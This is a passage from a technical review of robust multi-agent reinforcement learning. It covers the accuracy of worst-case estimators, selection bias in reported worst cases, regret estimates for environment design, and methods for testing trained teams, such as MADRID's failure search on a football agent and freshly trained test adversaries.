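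SHED's teacher also chooses environments to improve the student rather than to find the worst case, so it offers no minimax guarantee. Li, Tio and Varakantham tested only single agents. In a team, the student would also have to be scored with different partners, and even ten evaluation environments with five possible partners would require 50 evaluations after every training environment.

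## Checking whether the worst-case estimate can be trusted

The team trains on whichever group the worst-case estimator selects, so the estimator is useful only if that group is nearly as bad as the true worst one.

### How accurate the predictions have to be

For one state and joint action, let $r_g$ be the true expected reward under group $g$ and $f_g$ the bandit's prediction. Suppose no prediction is wrong by more than $e$. If the true worst group is $w$ and the bandit names group $c$, then

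$$r_c \;\le\; f_c + e \;\le\; f_w + e \;\le\; r_w + 2e$$

The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because the bandit selects the group with the lowest predicted reward. The true reward under the selected group is therefore at most $2e$ above the true worst-case reward.

For example, suppose $e = 1$ and the true rewards are −42 under group A and −40.1 under group B. The bandit might predict −41 for A and −41.1 for B. Both predictions are within 1 of the truth, but the bandit selects B as the worst case, so the team trains under B, where the true reward is 1.9 higher than under A.

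These errors add up over an episode. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the values the team learns from the named groups and the values it would learn from the true worst groups. At each step, the rewards differ by at most $2e$ and the discounted next values by at most $\gamma\Delta$, so

$$\Delta \le 2e + \gamma\Delta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

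With $e = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit on the error is 2/0.05, or 40. For a team that earns −42 at every step, and so has a value of −840, that is about 5%. A team that acts on the learned values has a worst-case return at most 40 below the best achievable one, because the learned values are never below a policy's worst-case return and exceed it by at most 40. The calculation assumes that the team computes its values exactly and that the group affects the reward but not the next state.

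Errors of this kind make training too optimistic, never too pessimistic, because the learning target uses the simulated reward instead of the prediction.

The bound is also conservative. If the bandit's predictions for a state are all 10 too high, the ranking of the groups doesn't change, so the error does no harm. If the worst group is more than $2e$ below the second worst, the bandit always picks it.

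### The lowest of several noisy estimates

An operator who wants to report how bad the worst case is faces the opposite bias. Suppose nine groups have the same true average return, and simulation estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error. The lowest estimate belongs to whichever group had the unluckiest runs. Measured in standard errors, all nine estimates lie above $-x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^9$, so the lowest of them averages

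$$-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 9x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^8\,dx \;\approx\; -1.49$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The reported worst case is therefore about 1.5 standard errors too low. For two groups the figure is 0.56, and for 21 groups it is 1.89. If nine traffic patterns all had a true average queue of 50 vehicles, measured with a standard error of 4, the longest measured queue would average 56.

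The bias almost disappears when one group is clearly the worst. In the Athens grid of Pei and colleagues, the longest average queue before robust training was 28 vehicles longer than the second longest. But successful robust training narrows such gaps, which increases the bias.

The remedy is to identify the worst group with one set of runs and measure it with another. Rutherford and colleagues do this when they test navigation policies on 10,000 random levels. They run ten episodes on each level, select the levels with the lowest success rates, and run the policy on those again. Without rerunning those levels, the bias could be large. If the policy's true success rate were 90% on every level, the worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of about 58%.

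Exhaustive search can bring the same bias into training. If a program simulates each of 21 equally bad groups once and uses the lowest reward in the target, the target is too low by about 1.9 standard deviations of a single step's reward. The warehouse bandit avoids this because the simulator draws a new reward after the bandit has chosen a group.

### What the warehouse bandit's error figure covers

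For the large warehouse, Liu and colleagues report prediction errors "below 1% of the recirculation rate". Taken literally, this means that if 5% of packages recirculate, the prediction is within 0.05 percentage points. If they meant one percentage point, the error at that rate could be as much as a fifth of the quantity the bandit predicts. Whether either error is small enough depends on the gaps between groups, which Liu and colleagues don't publish.

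The figure is also an average over 11-hour days, so the error in some contexts could be much larger. A bandit that is wrong by 0.1 in 99% of contexts and by 90 in the remaining 1% has an average error of about 1. The limit $2e/(1-\gamma)$ depends on the largest error, so it is 3,600 rather than the 40 that the average error would give. For the small warehouse, Liu and colleagues also tracked the largest error, which fell substantially during training.

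The large errors may come at particular times. In 25 test simulations, the bandit predicted poorly in the first hour, which contains 12 of the day's 132 decisions, and much better afterwards. Liu and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the choice of group affects recirculation more later in the day, when fewer chutes are free. That is reasonable for the immediate reward, but a destination keeps a chute until its vehicle is full or due to leave, so a poor allocation in the first hour can leave the team short of chutes later.

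The average training error also gives more weight to groups that the bandit picks more often. If the bandit wrongly rates a dangerous group as harmless, it seldom picks that group in training, so the mistake adds little to the average.

Finally, the bandit was trained on allocations made by the old policy. If the new team reaches each context at most ten times as often as the old policy did, the bandit's average prediction error is at most ten times its average error in training. The training error puts no limit on the error in contexts that the old policy never reached.

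The comparison with exhaustive search in the small warehouse is better evidence than these error figures because it measures how much the bandit's mistakes hurt the team. But the worst group in that warehouse hardly ever changes.

### When the group also changes the next state

In the large warehouse, the packages that arrive in one time step affect how many recirculate in the next. The worst group is then the one with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. These invented figures show how that can differ from the group with the lowest immediate reward:

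| Group | Immediate reward | Discounted next value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −300 | −350 |
| B | −40 | −345 | −385 |
| C | −20 | −355 | −375 |

The robust formula Liu and colleagues derive for this case takes the two minimums separately, so it combines group A's reward with group C's next value, for a total of −405. Checking the 21 groups would be enough to find the second minimum, because the expected next value under a mixture of groups is an average over those groups. Liu and colleagues consider this minimum intractable because it covers infinitely many mixtures. The next values also change throughout the team's training, which is a harder problem because a bandit that predicted them would have to keep relearning.

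They therefore use an approximation that takes the reward and the next value from the same group. They prove that it never gives a lower value than their formula, which takes the two minimums separately. In the example, the approximation gives −385. This seems correct, because the same packages determine both the reward and the next state, and no single group produces −405.

Using the bandit to choose the group causes more serious optimism. The bandit predicts only the immediate reward, so it selects group A and the target becomes −350. This would happen even if its predictions were perfect, so the limit of $2e/(1-\gamma)$ no longer applies. The traffic estimator has a similar weakness because its reward leaves out queues that last beyond the ten-minute window.

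Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing the bandit's worst-case returns with values they found by exploring many states and allocations. The relative error was less than 0.57%, which suggests that in this warehouse the group with the lowest immediate reward is usually also the worst overall, or close to it.

The 0.57% refers to one application of the Bellman operator, however, and errors in the same direction build up. Suppose the true worst-case reward is −1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.95, which gives a value of −20. If each application makes the result 0.57% too mild, the learned value $v$ satisfies

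$$v = 0.9943 \times (-1 + 0.95\,v)$$

The solution is about −17.9, an error of 10%. This is the extreme case, in which every state has the largest error. A direct check would compare a policy's learned value with its simulated worst-case return over whole days.

### Estimators frozen against an old policy

The warehouse and traffic estimators both stopped learning before robust training began, so they may select the worst cases for the old policy rather than the new one. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for traffic.

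Freezing is likely to do more harm in traffic than in the warehouse. The warehouse bandit's context includes the team's allocation, and the reward for a given state, allocation and group does not depend on which policy made the allocation. An accurate bandit would therefore stay accurate as the team improved, except in contexts it had never encountered. The traffic estimator's context contains only the speed and density at each junction, but its reward depends on the controller's decisions over 600 seconds. Once the controller changes, the same traffic and blend of demand produce a different waiting time, so even an estimator that was perfect for the old controller becomes inaccurate.

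One remedy is to retrain the estimator at intervals. For the traffic estimator, four more rounds, each as long as the first, would take twice as much simulation as the controller's robust retraining, although an estimator that starts from its previous parameters should need less. Rutherford and colleagues have some evidence on how often to update. Their method periodically selects new training levels for the current policy, and selecting them less often lowered performance in single-robot navigation. An estimator that follows only the controller's current weakness may let an old one return, so the designer should keep some earlier patterns in training.

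The second option is to train the estimator and the team together, as the 2026 traffic study on 25 junctions and Monaco did. The estimator is then never outdated for long, but it has to learn about a controller that keeps changing. In Athens, it would receive one reward for every 600 decisions at each junction. It would also need to discard old windows from its memory, because they record how earlier controllers performed.

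When the changes come from co-players, the designer can instead freeze the co-players and keep separate scores for each, as MAESTRO does. The scores still become inaccurate as the student learns, and this approach doesn't help with the nine traffic lights, which all learn at once.

### Do regret estimates measure regret?

Environment-design methods that search mazes or maps usually rely on estimated regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested whether two common estimates of regret identify useful training levels. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot crosses a cluttered 11-metre square using laser distance readings. The first estimate, positive value loss, counts only the steps where the agent does better than it predicted. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it predicts, averaged over the episode.

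They took a policy trained with maximum Monte Carlo scores and ran it on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, divided evenly into ten bins by success rate, from those the robot almost never solved to those it almost always solved. They then reran the policy on each one with ten parallel copies and compared the average scores with the success rates.

The regret estimates correlated positively with success rate, at 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. True regret should fall as the success rate $p$ rises, because regret on a solvable level is $1-p$ if a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The estimates therefore tended to give higher scores to levels where the robot had less left to learn. The even bins matter because the robot already solved most random levels. The analysis covers only one trained policy.

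Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value prediction, because the robot can detect only what is near it. Suppose the robot always solves a level for a return of 1 but predicts 0.8 because the level looks like harder ones. Maximum Monte Carlo then scores the level 0.2, although the true regret is 0. If the robot has always earned 0 on a solvable level but predicts a return of 0.3, the score is −0.3, although the true regret is 1.

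The levels stored during training showed the same problem. These are averages over three training runs:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| All random levels drawn | 69% | 0.01 |
| Selected for high learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

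Learnability is at most 0.25. By this measure, the levels that the regret-based methods stored were hardly more useful than random ones.

The last two rows come from their alternative, sampling for learnability. In the navigation tests it worked as follows:

1. The program draws 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each, without training.
2. It calculates the success rate and learnability for each level.
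3. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
4. The policy trains on levels from this set for 50 updates, and then the program starts again.

Selection bias affects this method too. If the policy attempts a level four times and its true success rate is 90%, it has a 5% chance of succeeding exactly twice. The level then receives the highest possible score by luck, so some of the selected levels will be easier than they appear.

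The method still led to more robust policies than replay, ACCEL and domain randomisation in single-robot navigation. To test whether the score was responsible, Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by learnability in the older methods and by positive value loss in their own. The older methods improved and theirs got worse. They also gave an equal score to every level that the robot solved only some of the time. This did worse than learnability but beat the regret-based methods, so excluding levels that the robot always or never solves accounts for much of the benefit.

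### Results with four robots

Rutherford and colleagues also trained teams of four robots, with five random seeds per method. For the regret-based methods, they calculated an estimate for each robot and averaged the four. The test used 10,000 random levels on which every robot had a route to its goal, though the routes might conflict. Adding up their published counts gives the number of levels with an average success rate of at least 90%:

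| Training method | Levels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Sampling for learnability | 8,284 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,096 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 6,843 |
| Replay, positive value loss | 6,507 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 4,943 |

All three regret-based methods did worse than choosing levels at random. Sampling for learnability was also best on hand-designed maps with one to ten robots.

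The methods had the same number of policy updates but used different amounts of computing time. On the same type of graphics card, sampling for learnability took about 25 hours per run and ACCEL about 18. More importantly, the analysis of the scores covered only a single robot, and Rutherford and colleagues left true regret out of the team experiment because it is hard to measure there. The team results show that training on these estimates worked badly, but not how far each estimate was from true regret.

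Regret estimates are still useful in some settings. In *Beyond Discrete Environments*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that regret-based methods generally outperformed traditional baselines in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. But even an accurate estimate may not identify the best training levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that an agent may learn nothing at its present stage from a level where it has a lot of room to improve.

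### Newer approximations of regret

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed an estimate called maximised negative advantage, which measures how far the agent's expected return falls from its peak. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze, 0.9 near the goal and 0.2 after it wanders off. If the predictions are right, a return of 0.9 was possible, so the agent has lost 0.7. Positive value loss would ignore the drop. The full score averages such losses over stretches of different lengths and all starting points in the episode.

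If the agent's predictions are too high, an unsolvable maze can receive a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level that the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for the same weakness and instead trains a classifier to predict which conditions are feasible.

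All the tests of maximised negative advantage used a single agent. The average success rates on hand-designed test levels, over eight training runs, were:

| Test levels and method | Maximum Monte Carlo | Positive value loss | Maximised negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, replay | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Mazes, ACCEL | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Mazes with a locked door, replay | 29% | 3% | 84% |
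| Mazes with a locked door, ACCEL | 72% | 45% | 90% |
| Sokoban, replay | 36% | 13% | 36% |
| Sokoban, ACCEL | 51% | 16% | 21% |

(Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into storage spaces.)

Agents trained with domain randomisation solved 52% of the mazes with a locked door, far more than those trained by replay with either of the older scores. Using an inaccurate score can therefore be much worse than using none. But on Sokoban, agents trained with domain randomisation solved nothing and those trained with sampling for learnability solved only 2%, so even replay with positive value loss was an improvement there.

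The new score performed worse than maximum Monte Carlo when combined with ACCEL on Sokoban. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so a score designed to find hard levels helps less. No estimate was best on every task, so a designer can't assume that an estimate that worked on mazes will work elsewhere.

The new score is also difficult to apply to a team because its derivation assumes a deterministic environment, where only the agent's own actions can worsen its prospects. A teammate's mistake may worsen them instead. At a traffic junction, the cause may be a burst of cars that no controller could have prevented.

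*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to positive value loss for how badly the agent predicts what happens next. It presents a theorem that the right weight on this term gives a tighter limit on the error in the regret estimate. The proof seems to treat the most these prediction errors could add to the regret as the amount they actually add. If they could add as much as 10 but actually add nothing, including the full 10 makes the estimate worse.

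### Checks to run on an estimator

A designer can check an estimator in four steps, starting before the team's robust training:

1. Compare it with exhaustive search on a sample of contexts. With 100 contexts, 21 groups and 20 runs of each, this takes 42,000 simulated steps, or about 70 hours at the six seconds per step implied by the warehouse timings. Half of the runs should identify the worst group and the other half should measure how much higher the reward is under the group the estimator named. That shortfall matters more than the rate of agreement. The designer should also compare the estimator with a rule that always names the most common worst group, since such a rule would do well in the small warehouse. The traffic estimator makes no predictions, so its blends should be compared with single patterns and random blends, starting from the same saved traffic.
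2. Break the errors down by context and by group. For the warehouse, this means separate figures for each hour, for different numbers of free chutes and for groups that the bandit seldom names. The largest errors should appear alongside the averages.
3. Measure the gap between the worst and second-worst groups in each context. Mistakes between nearly equal groups cost little. The contexts to worry about are those where the gap is large but the estimator still names the wrong group.
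4. Repeat the first three checks with the new policy, during training and at the end. The contexts should come from the new policy's own runs, and the simulations should cover every group, including those that were harmless to the old policy. If the shortfall has grown, the designer should retrain the estimator and continue training the team.

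## Testing whether the trained team is more robust

An accurate estimator doesn't guarantee a robust team. The team may not have trained long enough to cope with the hard conditions, or it may have improved under the worst groups but declined under others. A team trained with a poor estimator may also become more robust simply because it encountered varied conditions. The finished policy therefore needs its own tests, along with comparisons that show how much the adversary contributed.

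### Comparisons that isolate the adversary

A tester can train four kinds of team from the same starting policy, with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training:

- one on the groups that the estimator names;
- one on groups drawn at random from the same list;
- one on the worst groups according to exhaustive search;
- a set of specialists, each on one group alone.

The first three teams then run under every group, and each specialist runs under its own. If the specialists have trained well, the lowest of their rewards is a ceiling for any single team, because no team does better under that group than its specialist. Suppose the results are:

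| Training | Worst-case group reward |
|---|---|
| Random groups | −70 |
| Groups named by the estimator | −55 |
| Exhaustive search | −52 |
| Specialists (lowest reward on own group) | −48 |

In this invented case, choosing groups adversarially with the estimator gained 15, the estimator's mistakes cost 3, and a perfect single team could gain at most 4 more than the one trained by exhaustive search. Other results would point to different conclusions:

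- If the estimator's team only matches the random one but exhaustive search does better, adversarial training works and the estimator is too inaccurate.
- If all three teams match the specialists, variety is enough and the designer can drop the adversary.
- If all three fall well short of the specialists, the team may be unable to tell which group it faces, or the groups may require incompatible behaviour.
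- If the random team does best, the worst groups may be too hard to learn from.
- If the estimator's team beats exhaustive search, the likely causes are chance or a search that simulated each group too few times to rank them.

The small warehouse experiment included all four kinds of training, but its published results are averages over groups. The traffic studies lack the random comparison.

"The same amount of training" can mean equal simulated steps, equal policy updates or equal total computation. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots and gave each method the same limit on simulated steps. On one robot, the Go1, ACCEL used 214 million of its billion steps to score terrain without learning from it. PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the other methods because the limit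 didn't count its second learner. Comparing methods after equal numbers of policy updates shows which conditions teach the team more. An operator deciding whether to use an adversary should compare methods at equal total computation, including the estimator's training.

The random comparison also has to start from equally difficult conditions. ACCEL begins with easy terrain and edits it, so Gilewicz and colleagues added a control that trains on random easy terrain without selecting or editing anything. These are the Go1's success rates:

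| Training terrain | Random test terrain | Unfamiliar types of terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| ACCEL, starting from easy | 53.7% | 45.1% |

On random terrain, ACCEL seems to gain 19 percentage points over the first row, but training on easy terrain with no selection gains 27. On unfamiliar terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, ACCEL beats this easy-terrain control by 6.5 points. Which method is better therefore depends on the test set. For a team, the equivalent is to test on groups both inside and outside the training list.

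Each kind of training also needs several independent runs, because one method can outscore an equally good one by chance. With three runs of each, as in the kitchen study by You and colleagues, there is a 5% chance that every run of the first method outscores every run of the second. That chance falls to 0.4% with five runs of each.

### Average success in the worst environments

A tester can simulate every group on a short list but can only sample the environments a generator produces, and the single worst result in a sample depends heavily on luck. The average success rate in the worst $a$% of sampled environments, known in finance as the conditional value at risk, is a steadier measure. Rutherford and colleagues proposed it for generated levels and restricted the sample to solvable ones, because unsolvable levels would fill the worst $a$% for every policy.

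Suppose a tester samples 1,000 environments, runs the policy ten times in each and selects the 100 with the fewest successes. Policy C succeeds 80% of the time in every environment. Policy D succeeds 90% of the time in 900 environments and 50% of the time in the other 100. The expected results are:

| Policy | True success rate in the worst 10% | Same ten runs | Ten new runs in the selected environments |
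|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| D | 50% | 48% | 56% |

On the original runs, the two policies look similar in the worst tail, although C is far more reliable there. All of C's selected environments are ordinary ones where it did poorly by chance, so rerunning them removes that bad luck.

The new runs have a smaller bias in the other direction. For policy D, about 16 of the selected environments are easy ones that scored badly by chance and displaced truly hard ones. On average, the figure from the original runs is too low and the figure from the new runs is too high, unless the selection is perfect or, as with policy C, makes no difference. Reporting both therefore gives a range that should contain the true value, apart from sampling error. More runs per environment would narrow this range.

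Gilewicz and colleagues avoid a separate round of runs by testing every level in two batches. They rank the levels on the first batch and score them on the second, then do the reverse.

The new runs in the example above measure policy C's tail with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, but only for that one trained policy. The whole procedure has to be repeated for every training run, as in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, which uses ten training runs per method.

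Each policy also has its own worst environments, so two policies with the same score may fail in different ones. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compare policies on each environment separately. Even two identical policies would score differently in many environments by chance, so Gilewicz and colleagues calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Finding rare failures requires a search, because random sampling is a poor way to find them. If a team fails in one environment in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such environment. Even when the sample contains one, that failure barely changes the team's average score over the worst 100 environments.

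### Searching for failures in a football team

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues built such a search, called MADRID (*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, 2024), and used it on TiZero. TiZero is a team of agents that learned eleven-a-side simulated football over 45 days on a large computing cluster. Ten agents each control one player, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper.

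A scenario in MADRID is a starting position for the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stops if somebody scores. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and looks for a bad position with the ball starting in each one, because a search for the single worst position might return hundreds of versions of the same mistake.

It also needs something to compare TiZero with. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies, of which 48 were versions of TiZero saved during its training and three were the game's built-in easy, medium and hard bots. The archive therefore has 160 × 51 places, each for one ball position and one reference policy. After filling part of it with random positions, the search repeats these steps:

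1. It picks a stored position along with its reference policy.
2. It moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. It plays the new position four times with the reference policy against TiZero, and four times with TiZero against itself.
4. It estimates TiZero's regret from the difference in results.
5. It finds the cell where the ball now starts. If that place in the archive is empty or holds a position with lower regret, it stores the new one there.

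The estimate in step 4 is

$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}} = V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ is the reference policy, and $V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the average result for the first team when it plays the second from position $\theta$. A goal counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If the medium bot scores in three of its four attempts and neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the estimated regret is 0.75.

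On random positions, the average regret estimate was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference policies, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. But in about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining attempts ended without a goal. MADRID found high-regret positions all over the pitch, and the worst were generally close to the goal TiZero was defending.

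The videos show TiZero's players passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into their own goal. They always sprinted, even while shooting, which made them miss easy chances. Three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them. Samvelyan and colleagues describe eleven kinds of mistake. These descriptions are more useful to a designer than an average score because each suggests something to fix.

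A test of whether mutation was necessary kept the archive but drew every new position from scratch. At first this version did about as well as the one with mutation, but then it fell behind.

### Why a reference policy can prove only a weakness

The best possible policy does at least as well against TiZero as any reference policy does. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true regret:

$$V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) \;\le\; V^\theta(\pi^*, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

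If the easy bot reliably scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, TiZero has a weakness there, however bad the bot is in general. But an estimate of zero only shows that this reference policy did no better than TiZero. If none of the 51 policies can score from a position, the estimate there could be zero even if a better team would score every time. The saved versions of TiZero are especially likely to share its weaknesses.

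The bound holds for true averages, but four attempts give only a rough estimate of an average. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero each score half the time from some position and never concede. The true difference is zero, but with four attempts each, the estimated difference is 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. The archive keeps the highest estimate for each place, so it will include some of these chance results. Samvelyan and colleagues do not describe retesting the stored positions, so the figures of 90% and 70% may be somewhat too high. This selection bias is unlikely to explain the main result, since the version without mutation also kept its highest estimates and found less.

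Some real weaknesses don't matter in practice because the search can place players in arrangements that would never arise in a match. A tester could look for similar positions in recorded games before deciding what to fix.

The same search would work for traffic lights. The cells could group traffic patterns by the share of cars arriving from the north and the share heading for the centre, and the reference policies could include older controllers and a fixed timetable. Any cell where the timetable produces shorter waits than the trained team would be a proven weakness. If the designer then trains the team on these failures, the next test should start a new search, because the old archive shows where the team was weak before retraining.

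### Training a new adversary for the test

A team's results against its training adversary can be misleading about its robustness. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tested cooperative teams in which an attacker takes control of one agent. The tasks were six StarCraft II battles and one in which ten robots must gather in one place. For each trained team, the researchers froze the other agents' policies and trained a new attacker to minimize the team's reward. They repeated this for each agent the attacker might control and for five training runs of every method. Freezing the team makes the attacker's task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the other agents' policies no longer change while it learns.

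Four earlier defences performed well against the adversaries they were trained with but failed against new adversaries. Three treat all the other agents as possible adversaries, which, according to the study, makes the team either too cautious or too weakly defended. The fourth trains against each possible attacker separately, and the study suggests that none of these attackers trained long enough to become dangerous. High reward during adversarial training can therefore result from a weak adversary rather than a strong team.

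The study's own method uses no adversary. It trains the team to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the agents' history of observations and actions, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is their joint action, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much the history reveals about the action. A faulty agent influences its teammates through what they observe, so making their actions depend less on their observations limits the damage. If the weight $\lambda$ is too large, the agents stop responding to anything useful, and in one battle their performance collapsed both with and without an attacker.

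This method withstood the new attackers better than the four defences did, and it earned 14% more reward than the best of them on ten physical robots. The researchers expect it to be less effective than explicit worst-case training when there are few possible threats. The warehouse, with its 21 groups, may be such a case, so the result supports better tests more strongly than it supports abandoning adversaries.

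Later results, such as the StarCraft experiments by Kazari and Dán, also show that a defence's effectiveness can depend on the attack. Samvelyan and colleagues cite a more extreme example from Go. Researchers trained attackers that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, although human amateurs easily beat the same attackers.

A test adversary should therefore start from scratch against the frozen final team and keep training until the team's return stops falling. Several adversaries with different random starting points are better than one, because any one of them may get stuck. The tester should report the lowest return that can be reproduced in new runs. That return is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return, because a stronger adversary might lower it further. Similarly, a reference policy gives only a lower bound on regret, because a better policy might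 achieve a higher return.

The test adversary can also have abilities that the training adversary lacked. For the traffic lights, it could plan several ten-minute windows ahead to build up a jam. For the large warehouse, if each group lasts all day, the tester can run all 21 groups instead of using a learned adversary. At six seconds per simulated step, running each group for 20 days would take about 92 hours in total, a tenth of the estimated time for exhaustive search throughout training.

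### What random variety achieves without an adversary

Training a robust team may not require an adversary. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* tests how well random environments alone can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Its generator takes the walls of one of five standard Overcooked kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It puts the essential items within reach so the cooks can always complete the task. It can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. The agent trains only with itself, in a new random kitchen each time.

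The researchers compared it with agents trained in a single kitchen, some with copies of themselves, some with a varied population of partners, and some with a partner that partly acts at random. Every method had three billion training steps and six training runs. The tests then paired agents from separate runs, which had never met:

- In the five standard kitchens, the agent trained on random kitchens earned the most on average, even though its training excluded those five and each rival had trained in the kitchen where it was tested.
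- In 100 new generated kitchens, the agents trained with varied or partly random partners earned nothing at all, while the agent trained on random kitchens still cooperated.
- Another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen improved the agent's cooperation there but reduced its performance in the new kitchens.

This is likely because a pair that always cooks in the same kitchen can settle on an arbitrary habit, such as always walking clockwise, which fails with a partner who walks the other way. A habit tied to one kitchen's layout is of little use in another, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn what the task requires.

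Eighty people also played with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The agent trained on random kitchens scored higher than the population-trained agent but lower than the one trained in those same two kitchens with a partly random partner. People nevertheless rated the agent trained on random kitchens highest, and it bumped into them least often.

Zhang and colleagues showed with a foraging game that random layouts don't remove every arbitrary habit. In Overcooked, they placed agents trained separately on random layouts beside a pot, each holding an onion. Some tended to use the pot, while others tended to move away. Training with varied partners helped, but partner variety doesn't always help. When the 2025 researchers combined random kitchens with a partly random partner, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs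 a larger network and longer training.

Neither study trained an adversary on the same generator, so they don't show whether adversarial search would have added anything. A smaller kitchen experiment by You and colleagues suggests that it can, since their return-based adversary outperformed random layouts with the human proxy. The scores for the 100 generated kitchens are averages, which could hide complete failure in a few kitchens.

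An adversary should add most when the conditions that cause failures are rare. In ten million random episodes, a feature that occurs in one kitchen in a thousand comes up about 10,000 times, which may be plenty to learn from, but a feature that occurs in one kitchen in a billion will probably never come up. An adversary should also add more when simulation takes so much compute that the team can train on only a few thousand episodes, because random sampling will then miss much more.

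When the list of groups is short, random choice already covers all of them. With 21 groups, it spends about 5% of training on the worst one, and an adversary can only increase that share, which may just save time. But if the groups call for different behaviour, random training leads to the policy with the best average, like policy A in the first traffic example, however long it continues, while an adversary can lead to policy B. A tester can distinguish the two cases by training both teams for longer and measuring their worst-case group rewards again. If the gap between the teams closes, the adversary only saved time, and if it persists, random training was probably leading to a different policy.
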